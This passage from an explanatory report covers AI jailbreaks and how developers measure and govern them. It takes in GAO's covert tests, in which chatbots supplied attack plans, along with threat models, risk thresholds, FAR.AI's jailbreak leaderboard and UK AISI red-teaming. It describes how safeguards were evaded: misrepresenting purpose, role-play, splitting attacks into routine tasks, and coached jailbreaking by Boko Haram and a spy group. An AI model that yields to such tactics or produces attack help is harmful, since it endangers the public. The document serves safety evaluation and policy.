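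AI companies already meet some of the conditions in some of their work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. Anthropic therefore met the conditions for measurement, a deadline and a record, at least for this piece of testing work. The published goal did not require anyone outside Anthropic to check the comparison.

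Another Anthropic disclosure shows why measurement has to include checking whether a safeguard is running. In August 2026 the company reported that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also downgraded its own verdict from February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A test of how well the classifiers resist attack would not have detected the gap. The record did, however, lead the company to change a judgement it had already published.

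### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested what happens when a determined user ignores a model's refusals. It already knew that safeguards could fail, having stated in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published that December, that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. GAO ran the tests in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November.

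GAO chose the four most-used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped it select two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the platforms A to D so that readers could not match a result to a product.

The developers did not know about the tests. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from published research, all of which failed. They then improvised, adapting each message to the previous answer. A test was to end when the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

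GAO investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards on all four platforms, in under 12 hours each. The safeguards had responded to their prompts by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. GAO then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged that every platform had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack. The plans contained mistakes. On one site visit, investigators found that a platform had put roads in the wrong places, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

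The companies did not deny the basic finding. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, and said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail, as FedScoop reports in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

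### What the tests can and cannot show

GAO tested each platform once, which is enough to prove that a failure was possible but not to say how often it happens. The four results together say a little more. If a campaign like GAO's succeeds with probability p, and the four campaigns were independent and equally difficult, then:

P(four successes in four) = p⁴

The probability of four successes in four campaigns falls below 5 per cent when p, the chance that a campaign succeeds, is less than about 0.47, so this result would be surprising if such campaigns usually failed. But the same team ran all the campaigns, and the products and scenarios differed, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It also applies to campaigns that last several hours and involve many messages, which are very different from a single prompt.

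The tests can't be used to rank the companies either. Even if the labels weren't anonymous, a platform that gave way on one scenario might have resisted the other. The results also don't apply directly to models the companies have released since.

A larger gap is that the tests did not measure uplift. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It is plausible that they saved time, but no comparison group attempted the same task with search engines and books. Federal investigators may also be more persistent, or better at judging an answer, than the ordinary people they pretended to be. Nobody carried out a plan, so the tests show only that experts found the information workable.

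OpenAI's letter to GAO exposes a problem in how companies count failures. OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9 per cent, yet GAO counted ChatGPT among the four platforms that supplied a viable plan. Both counts could be right, because OpenAI assessed individual answers and GAO assessed what a user had obtained by the end. A company that limits only the share of bad answers could meet its limit while users still obtain complete plans. A limit on misuse needs to cover whole conversations, and preferably all of a user's activity.

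Of the seven conditions, the GAO episode provided an outside check but little public evidence of the others. In the replies that Mascaro quotes, no company mentions an owner, a limit or a deadline. These are short quotations from long letters, so they can't show that the companies lack these things, and GAO tested the companies' products, not their internal arrangements. Who has the power to restrict a product, for example, differs from company to company. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended and the investigators had their plan. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

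The companies' claims of improvement are also hard to assess until someone repeats the tests. GAO can report to Congress but can't order a company to fix anything. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans a hearing on AI risks after the new Congress begins in January 2027. The committee could ask each company for the results of a repeat test, which would be far more informative than another assurance.

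### How a known flaw becomes normal

People can come to see an alarming flaw as ordinary without ever deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

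Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals, although the design was supposed to prevent this. They analysed the damage, found reasons to believe the joint would still hold, including a backup seal, and classified the risk as acceptable. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the next case of damage became easier to accept, even when it was worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal.

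Vaughan argued that NASA's managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that their decisions looked reasonable to them at each step. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Her argument suggests that a list of conditions may not be enough to control a risk. NASA had a manager responsible for the boosters, engineers who inspected them after flights, formal reviews before every launch and people with the authority to stop one. In 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for flight after flight.

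NASA met several of the seven conditions on paper, but the limit failed because NASA moved it to accommodate each new result. A developer can guard against this by writing its limit before testing and requiring someone outside the product team to approve any change. It should keep the old limit on file beside the new one, with the reason for the change, so that a later reviewer can see how far the limit has moved.

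Developers can get used to jailbreaks even more easily, because they may never learn that someone used one to cause harm, whereas the boosters came back with damage that engineers could see and measure. A year without a known disaster may be due to good safeguards, poor detection or a lack of capable attackers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI company has drifted in the way Vaughan described, but one warning sign would be a type of jailbreak that once delayed a release and now appears in launch documents as an expected limitation.

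### The case for tolerating most jailbreaks

Some security specialists think jailbreaking gets too much attention. In *Jailbreaking*, an article for the security company Blue41, Tim Van hamme writes that companies don't care about it, "and we cannot (entirely) disagree". Van hamme argues that a jailbreak provides little that an attacker couldn't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities. Serious attackers also have easier routes, such as fine-tuning a commercial model or downloading an open-weight one with its refusals already removed. Altering a model takes effort once, while a jailbreak prompt may stop working after the next update.

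There are good reasons to leave some known jailbreaks unpatched. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem or a summary of an encyclopaedia article does almost no harm. Patching it takes engineers away from more serious work, and the patch may make the model refuse more harmless requests. There is precedent in software, where CISA's directive lets agencies leave the least risky flaws until the next upgrade. Some AI vendors go further and exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether.

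But the argument depends on facts that change. Van hamme calls the present situation temporary, because more capable models with more autonomy will make the same failures more dangerous. The GAO tests already complicate the claim about availability, because assembling scattered facts into a plan takes time and skill, and a model may save the time and supply the skill. The public availability of an answer is therefore a poor measure of uplift.

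One sample answer is also a poor guide to how much harm a jailbreak can do. A researcher may cautiously demonstrate a technique on a trivial request, even though it would work equally well on a dangerous one. And if the developer leaves a jailbreak unfixed because it seems harmless in today's model, it may enable serious harm in next year's.

Tolerating a jailbreak is a decision about risk, so it needs an owner, a limit and a review. Suppose a company receives a report of a role-play prompt that makes its model write instructions for picking a simple lock. The head of safeguards could sign a short note accepting the flaw in the current model because hobbyists publish the same instructions. The note would state that testers had tried the prompt on the company's list of prohibited weapons and cyber requests and that it had failed on all of them. It would lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the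 company released a stronger model or anyone got the prompt to work on a listed request. If the prompt did work on a listed request, in this model or the next, the deadline for containment would also begin. One note could cover a whole class of similar reports, so the paperwork need not grow with every new prompt.

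## Identifying the misuse that matters and setting limits

Before a company can test a jailbreak against a list of prohibited requests, somebody has to draw up the list. Because a general-purpose model can help with almost any crime, this requires choosing among an enormous number of possible harms. Developers use threat models to choose, and then write limits based on them.

### Writing a threat model

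A threat model is a short account of how a particular kind of attacker could use a system to cause a particular harm. It covers who the attacker is, what they lack, which missing step the system would supply, and how bad the result would be.

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a regional hospital. Its members can write convincing emails and buy stolen passwords, but none can turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack. If a model wrote the attack code, the group could lock the hospital's records, and staff might have to send emergency patients elsewhere for two weeks. The model's developer therefore has a strong reason to restrict attack code, but little reason to restrict help with emails, which the group can already write.

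*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It advises developers to map the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, so that they can look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. It also advises them to write down their assumptions. In the hospital example, one assumption is that the group can't simply hire someone to write the code. If such services became cheap, the AI model would help the group less, and the developer would need to revise the threat model.

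A formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows why bottlenecks matter:

Risk = N × P_success × H

N is the number of attacks attempted each year, P_success is the chance that an attacker completes the whole chain, and H is the expected harm from a successful attack. P_success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

In a hypothetical case, 10 groups a year attempt a biological attack that takes five steps, with success rates of 50, 20, 10, 50 and 20 per cent. Each group has a one in 1,000 chance of completing all five. If a successful attack causes 1,000 casualties, the expected harm is 10 casualties a year. A model that makes success at the first step certain doubles this to 20, while one that raises the third step's success rate from 10 to 50 per cent increases it fivefold, to 50.

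AI mostly helps with steps that depend on information, such as planning and reviewing the scientific literature. It helps less with steps that need materials or hands-on skill, although *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may be making those steps easier. Attackers may also lack the motive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population risk losing recruits and legitimacy if they kill indiscriminately. A threat model in which lack of knowledge is the only obstacle will therefore overstate how much a chatbot can increase the risk.

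### What attackers have used models for

The most detailed evidence of terrorist use comes from Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). They described using AI to troubleshoot weapons, refine explosive devices, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, supplied laptops and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak. Both main factions then set up specialist units to manage the AI accounts and pass answers to commanders.

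Members of rival factions gave similar accounts in the interviews, so it is fairly certain that both factions made organised use of AI. How much the group gained is an inference. Former fighters credited AI with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but Juelich did not measure the gain or claim that AI made any attack possible. Reports differ on how recent the evidence is. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports use as late as mid-2025, while ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved in 2024. Either way, the study can't show whether the same methods would work against today's safeguards.

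Boko Haram needed jailbreaks for only some of this, because many of its questions were general or dual-use. Commanders asked how to get past the trenches around military bases, according to ADF Magazine, and a model would probably answer the same question from a civil engineer. Models sometimes refused requests about explosives and attack planning. Trained users then worked around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or moved to another account. A threat model for a group like this should assume persistent users who have coaching and several accounts.

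Anthropic's own investigations provide a different kind of evidence, because the company can see what users asked its models to do. In November 2025 it reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on technology companies and government agencies, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators jailbroke Claude by fairly ordinary means, posing as a security firm doing authorised tests and splitting the attack into tasks that looked routine. The company's records are good evidence of how the group used Claude, but its conclusion that the Chinese state sponsored the group is harder for outsiders to check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, also mention in passing Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks.

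Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, keeps a wider count. *Guardrails Under Test*, its July 2026 article in a West Point journal, cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. A link means that an attacker used a model, but the victims might have died even without it.

The same article suggests that many attackers would not need a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, sending each request only once, in a single message. About a third of the answers gave real help with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would return. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the testers changed only the stated purpose to research. Because 23 of the 27 models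 were open-weight, and two of the 27 had had their safety training deliberately removed, these averages are a poor guide to any one leading product. Claude, for example, ranked among the safest models.

Some specialists still doubt that AI will change terrorism much. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit this view quite well. The group used chatbots for many military problems, but its use remained conventional even though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

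However, conventional attacks are largely missing from developers' safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists the threats covered by 12 companies' policies. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common, and no company's list includes bombings or shootings with ordinary weapons. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that laboratories should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones.

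The risk formula partly supports this, since frequent attacks with moderate harm can cause as much total harm as a rare catastrophe. But a single engineered pandemic could kill more people than decades of bombings, and many questions about conventional attacks are hard to separate from questions about farming, engineering or history. Conventional attacks therefore deserve their own written limit, though not necessarily safeguards as strict as those for biological weapons.

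### Threats without a precedent

A list based only on past cases will miss new kinds of harm. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios as well as estimating probabilities, because nobody can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. A vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, but analysts can limit this effect by checking what the attacker would need at each step.

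In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has happened and work out which decisions led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and their colleagues examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

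A prediction is falsifiable if some possible event would prove it wrong. "Terrorists will make more use of AI" is hardly falsifiable, because almost anything would confirm it. A developer could instead predict that the first major attacker will use an open-weight model. If the attacker used a closed model, the developer would know it had misjudged the threat to its own service. Nobody can check this prediction until a major attack happens, but a developer can learn sooner by also predicting smaller events, such as what the next 50 accounts it bans for weapons requests will have asked for.

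### Capability thresholds and remaining risk

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to halting release. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's review used one. At that time, Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain the weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

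According to the Frontier Model Forum, thresholds for cyberattacks have converged on two dangers: a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that runs a whole attack without human help. Companies define these dangers with different degrees of precision. Amazon's threshold specifies an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. One of Meta's specifies an outcome that an evaluator could test on a purpose-built network: an automated break-in to a corporate network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in.

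A residual-risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains once safeguards are in place. In the invented biological case, the model raised expected casualties from 10 to 50 a year. Safeguards don't change the model's underlying ability, so it crosses a capability threshold with or without them. If safeguards deny the model's help to nine groups in ten, expected casualties fall to 14 a year (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50), four more than without the model. A developer that tolerated at most five additional casualties a year could release the model with those safeguards but not without them.

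This second kind of threshold is closer to what people care about, and it gives a developer credit for safeguards that work. But whether a model crosses it depends on estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, commenting on the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, advised against letting a comparison of risk estimates with risk thresholds decide whether to release a model. They wanted the guidelines to allow capability thresholds as well. The Frontier Model Forum likewise finds capability easier to measure than risk, though still difficult.

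In practice, capability thresholds are hard to separate from decisions about acceptable risk. Under the OpenAI policy in METR's review, a model that crossed the High threshold could be released only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The policy's standard gives no number, so someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. A sensible arrangement uses the capability threshold as the trigger for action and states separately what the safeguards must achieve. The safeguard target can be something testers can observe, such as how many hours a skilled team needs to get prohibited help, so that nobody has to guess the annual number of attacks.

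### Anthropic's four categories for cyber requests

A capability threshold applies to a whole model, so it doesn't determine whether the model should answer a particular question. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories and published what its classifiers should do with each.

| Category | General examples | Intended response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
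| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of water or power supplies | Block | Attackers gain far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until access controls improve | Professionals do this work daily, but so do attackers |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Most use is defensive |
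| Benign use | Repairing known flaws; analysing security logs | Allow | Little or no chance of abuse |

The line between the top two categories depends on more than whether defenders use a technique. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software, yet it prohibits help with this because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it often. It treats break-in tests differently because the legitimate and criminal versions can be identical except for who does the work and whether the owner has agreed. The company therefore says its block on high-risk requests will last until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

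Searching for software flaws can be high or low risk. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and treats flaws that other models can find as low risk. It reasons that defenders benefit more than attackers when a flaw becomes known and somebody repairs it, so blocking Fable 5 from finding flaws that many models can already find would mainly hurt defenders. Anthropic blocks automatic generation of attack code in either case.

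The benign category includes repairing flaws that someone has already identified, yet the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak began with roughly this kind of request.

The list of what these classifiers cover also leaves out some harms that people might expect to find, including fraud that involves no malicious software, game cheating, and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Other classifiers cover some of these topics, and Anthropic does not consider every excluded topic harmful. An outsider therefore can't tell from this list whether the company restricts a particular scam.

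### How limits go wrong

Many limits are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been breached. Company thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must still judge what these words mean. Two companies could draw opposite conclusions from identical test results, and one company could change its conclusion after announcing a release date. A limit is harder to reinterpret if it specifies the attacker's skill, the time and other tools available, and the result that counts as a failure.

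A limit can also move as models improve. Anthropic's limit on finding flaws depends on what other widely available models can do, so a competitor's release can turn a high-risk request into a low-risk one. This is reasonable when judging what Fable 5 adds. But if every company sets its limit this way, each release can loosen the limit for the next, and attackers can get more help overall without any company breaching its policy. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it exaggerates what one more model gives attackers in 2026, who already have many tools that did not exist in 2021. A developer could report both comparisons.

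The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they always have a further limit defined. The rule alone does not stop a developer from redefining a level just before a model reaches it.

Some developers and testers count refusals when they should measure harm. In the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway. A program that checked only how each answer began could therefore report a refusal rate of 72 per cent. Counting refusals can also overstate harm, because a model may comply with a dangerous request but give an answer too inaccurate to help anyone.

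Refusal rates depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. Models in the benchmark refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection), planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. A company that tested only requests about explosives would see a high refusal rate, but attackers need that kind of help only occasionally. The GAO tests also showed that a user can assemble a workable plan from a conversation in which most individual answers look acceptable.

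For the hospital extortion threat, a more useful limit would count completed attack steps. It might read: "Testers with basic computing skills will have 40 hours and several accounts to try to produce working attack code for newly published flaws while safeguards are running. Their success rate must not be more than five percentage points above that of a comparison group using only the tools on a list dated 1 December 2026." That limit would not cover a group like GTG-1002, whose members may already know how to write the code and may use a model to attack more targets at once. The developer would need another limit for them, perhaps on how much of an attack the model can carry out without human help.

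## Testing whether safeguards hold

The proposed limit for the hospital threat already determines much of the test design, which calls for testers with basic skills, 40 hours and several accounts. Published tests differ on these points, and their results can look contradictory. In summer 2026, one group of researchers found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while another had found at least one in every round of testing.

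### What to measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help. The rate depends on whether repeated tries at the same request count separately. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests ten times each, and the model complies once with each of 20 requests. The success rate is 2 per cent per attempt (20 of 1,000) but 20 per cent per request. The second figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

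Testers can also measure how long skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that for some kinds of request, expert effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart, which is like the difference between ten minutes and nearly seven hours. But each measurement usually comes from one team on one occasion, and a team that has attacked earlier models already knows techniques that a newcomer would have to discover.

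A third option is to divide the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out salaries, software and any accounts the provider closes.

### Attackers, access and judges

A static attack sends text prepared in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's replies. Adaptive attacks are usually stronger and cost more to run. Testing budgets vary enormously. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of its safety testing, the company spent over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks.

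Testers' access matters as much as their budget. An ordinary customer sees only an answer or a refusal. OpenAI gave UK AISI "grey box" access, which included the exact wording of its policies, live classifier labels and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. Testers with this information find flaws faster, so their times probably understate how long an outsider would need. The tests are still useful to the developer, which wants to find the flaws before a more patient attacker does.

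Testers must also choose between attacking the model alone and attacking the whole product. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation without the safeguards that surround the model in production. The evaluation therefore tests whether training has made the model more robust, but gives little evidence of what a customer could get from the product.

Researchers then have to decide which answers count as harmful. Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers use other models as judges and check a sample by hand. The judges' mistakes can change the result considerably.

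### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The broadest public comparison of leading products comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that also tests models for developers before release. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

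They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of those went on to 24 new requests, and attacks that again worked on half went on to all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one domain.

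| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor above $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. Across models and domains, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

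Older models from the same companies gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks. In biology, Grok 4.3 yielded ten with expert guidance, and Grok 4.5 yielded none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 or did worse. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards only in biology.

The $58 is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak:

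cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

This attacker runs a cheap screen on each candidate and pays for a full test only if the candidate looks promising. The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten separate tricks. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak would cost from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the assumptions changed the costs but left the ranking the same.

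FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the paper. It puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, apparently a simple average, but the fuller estimate is $206. It also says the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, but the paper requires success in only one domain and reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

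The researchers calculated the $14,000 floor for jailbreaking Fable 5 from the fact that none of their attempts succeeded. It applies to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit, so it does not estimate what a skilled team would pay. Grok 4.5 has the same floor in biology.

### How well the judges worked

Three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, scored every answer. One rated compliance, another rated relevance, and the third measured the share of expected harmful details in the answer. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. Red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand and, after rechecking the disagreements, found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. The jailbreak counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

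The graders' errors matter most in biology, where they missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If they missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent bar. Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks show that attacks could still reach that bar. All four developers' systems also blocked at least 80 per cent of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. So the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is probably mostly real, but it is weaker evidence than the same result in cyber, where the graders missed only 11 per cent.

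The study shows that an attacker could get detailed harmful answers from two of the models, but nobody checked whether those answers were accurate or gave real uplift.

### The UK institute's results

UK AISI's specialists work on one product at a time and adjust their attacks as they go. In April 2026, they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked through many steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

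The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI improved the system. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round before the system card appeared in July. Testers often needed only hours to find one, and some of the jailbreaks supported long agentic tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. They also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

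CNAS reports that within days the institute also jailbroke Fable 5 for longer agentic work. Yet in its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no tester, including UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak unlocked too few cyber capabilities to meet Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that US government researchers had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", a description that includes no number for outsiders to compare.

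### What the system cards add

Before launch, Anthropic ran a public bug bounty on Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks but no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. In Anthropic's automated red-teaming, an attacking system pursued offensive cyber tasks over 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4 per cent of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic tasks in the production system.

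OpenAI measured how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability an attacker could use. It took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

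This tests a repair well because it measures completed tasks instead of single answers. But the final result of zero applies to one attack that the engineers already knew about. The same limit applies to Anthropic's report that a new classifier blocks the technique behind the Fable 5 suspension in over 99 per cent of cases. To learn whether a repair generalises, a developer has to test it with attacks its engineers have not seen.

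### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.5 offers the clearest comparison. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak for it, but UK AISI's experts had produced one in six hours. Much of the difference comes from how the attackers worked. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running such a search for every combination would have cost too much. Their result therefore shows that a large sample of prepared attacks failed, whereas UK AISI's experts could study each failure and try something else.

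The results for Opus 4.8 show the same contrast. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks, while attacks in Anthropic's test had a 56.6 per cent success rate. The tasks also differed here. FAR.AI scored written answers to requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, while Anthropic's attacker sometimes only had to get files encrypted on a remote server. Safeguards may reasonably be less strict for a simple task than for chemical weapon instructions.

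Timing also matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI tested in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute had reported. But on 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote of a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from the model. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the leaderboard paper, so at least one of the people behind the model's clean result did not take it as proof of security.

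A successful attack in these tests is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. Finding 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries proves that a product is weak, whatever other testers find, while finding none shows only that a particular kind of attacker failed. Together, the results suggest that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that specialists could still make progress against the first two within hours or days.

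### What zero successes can prove

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that produce no successes. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

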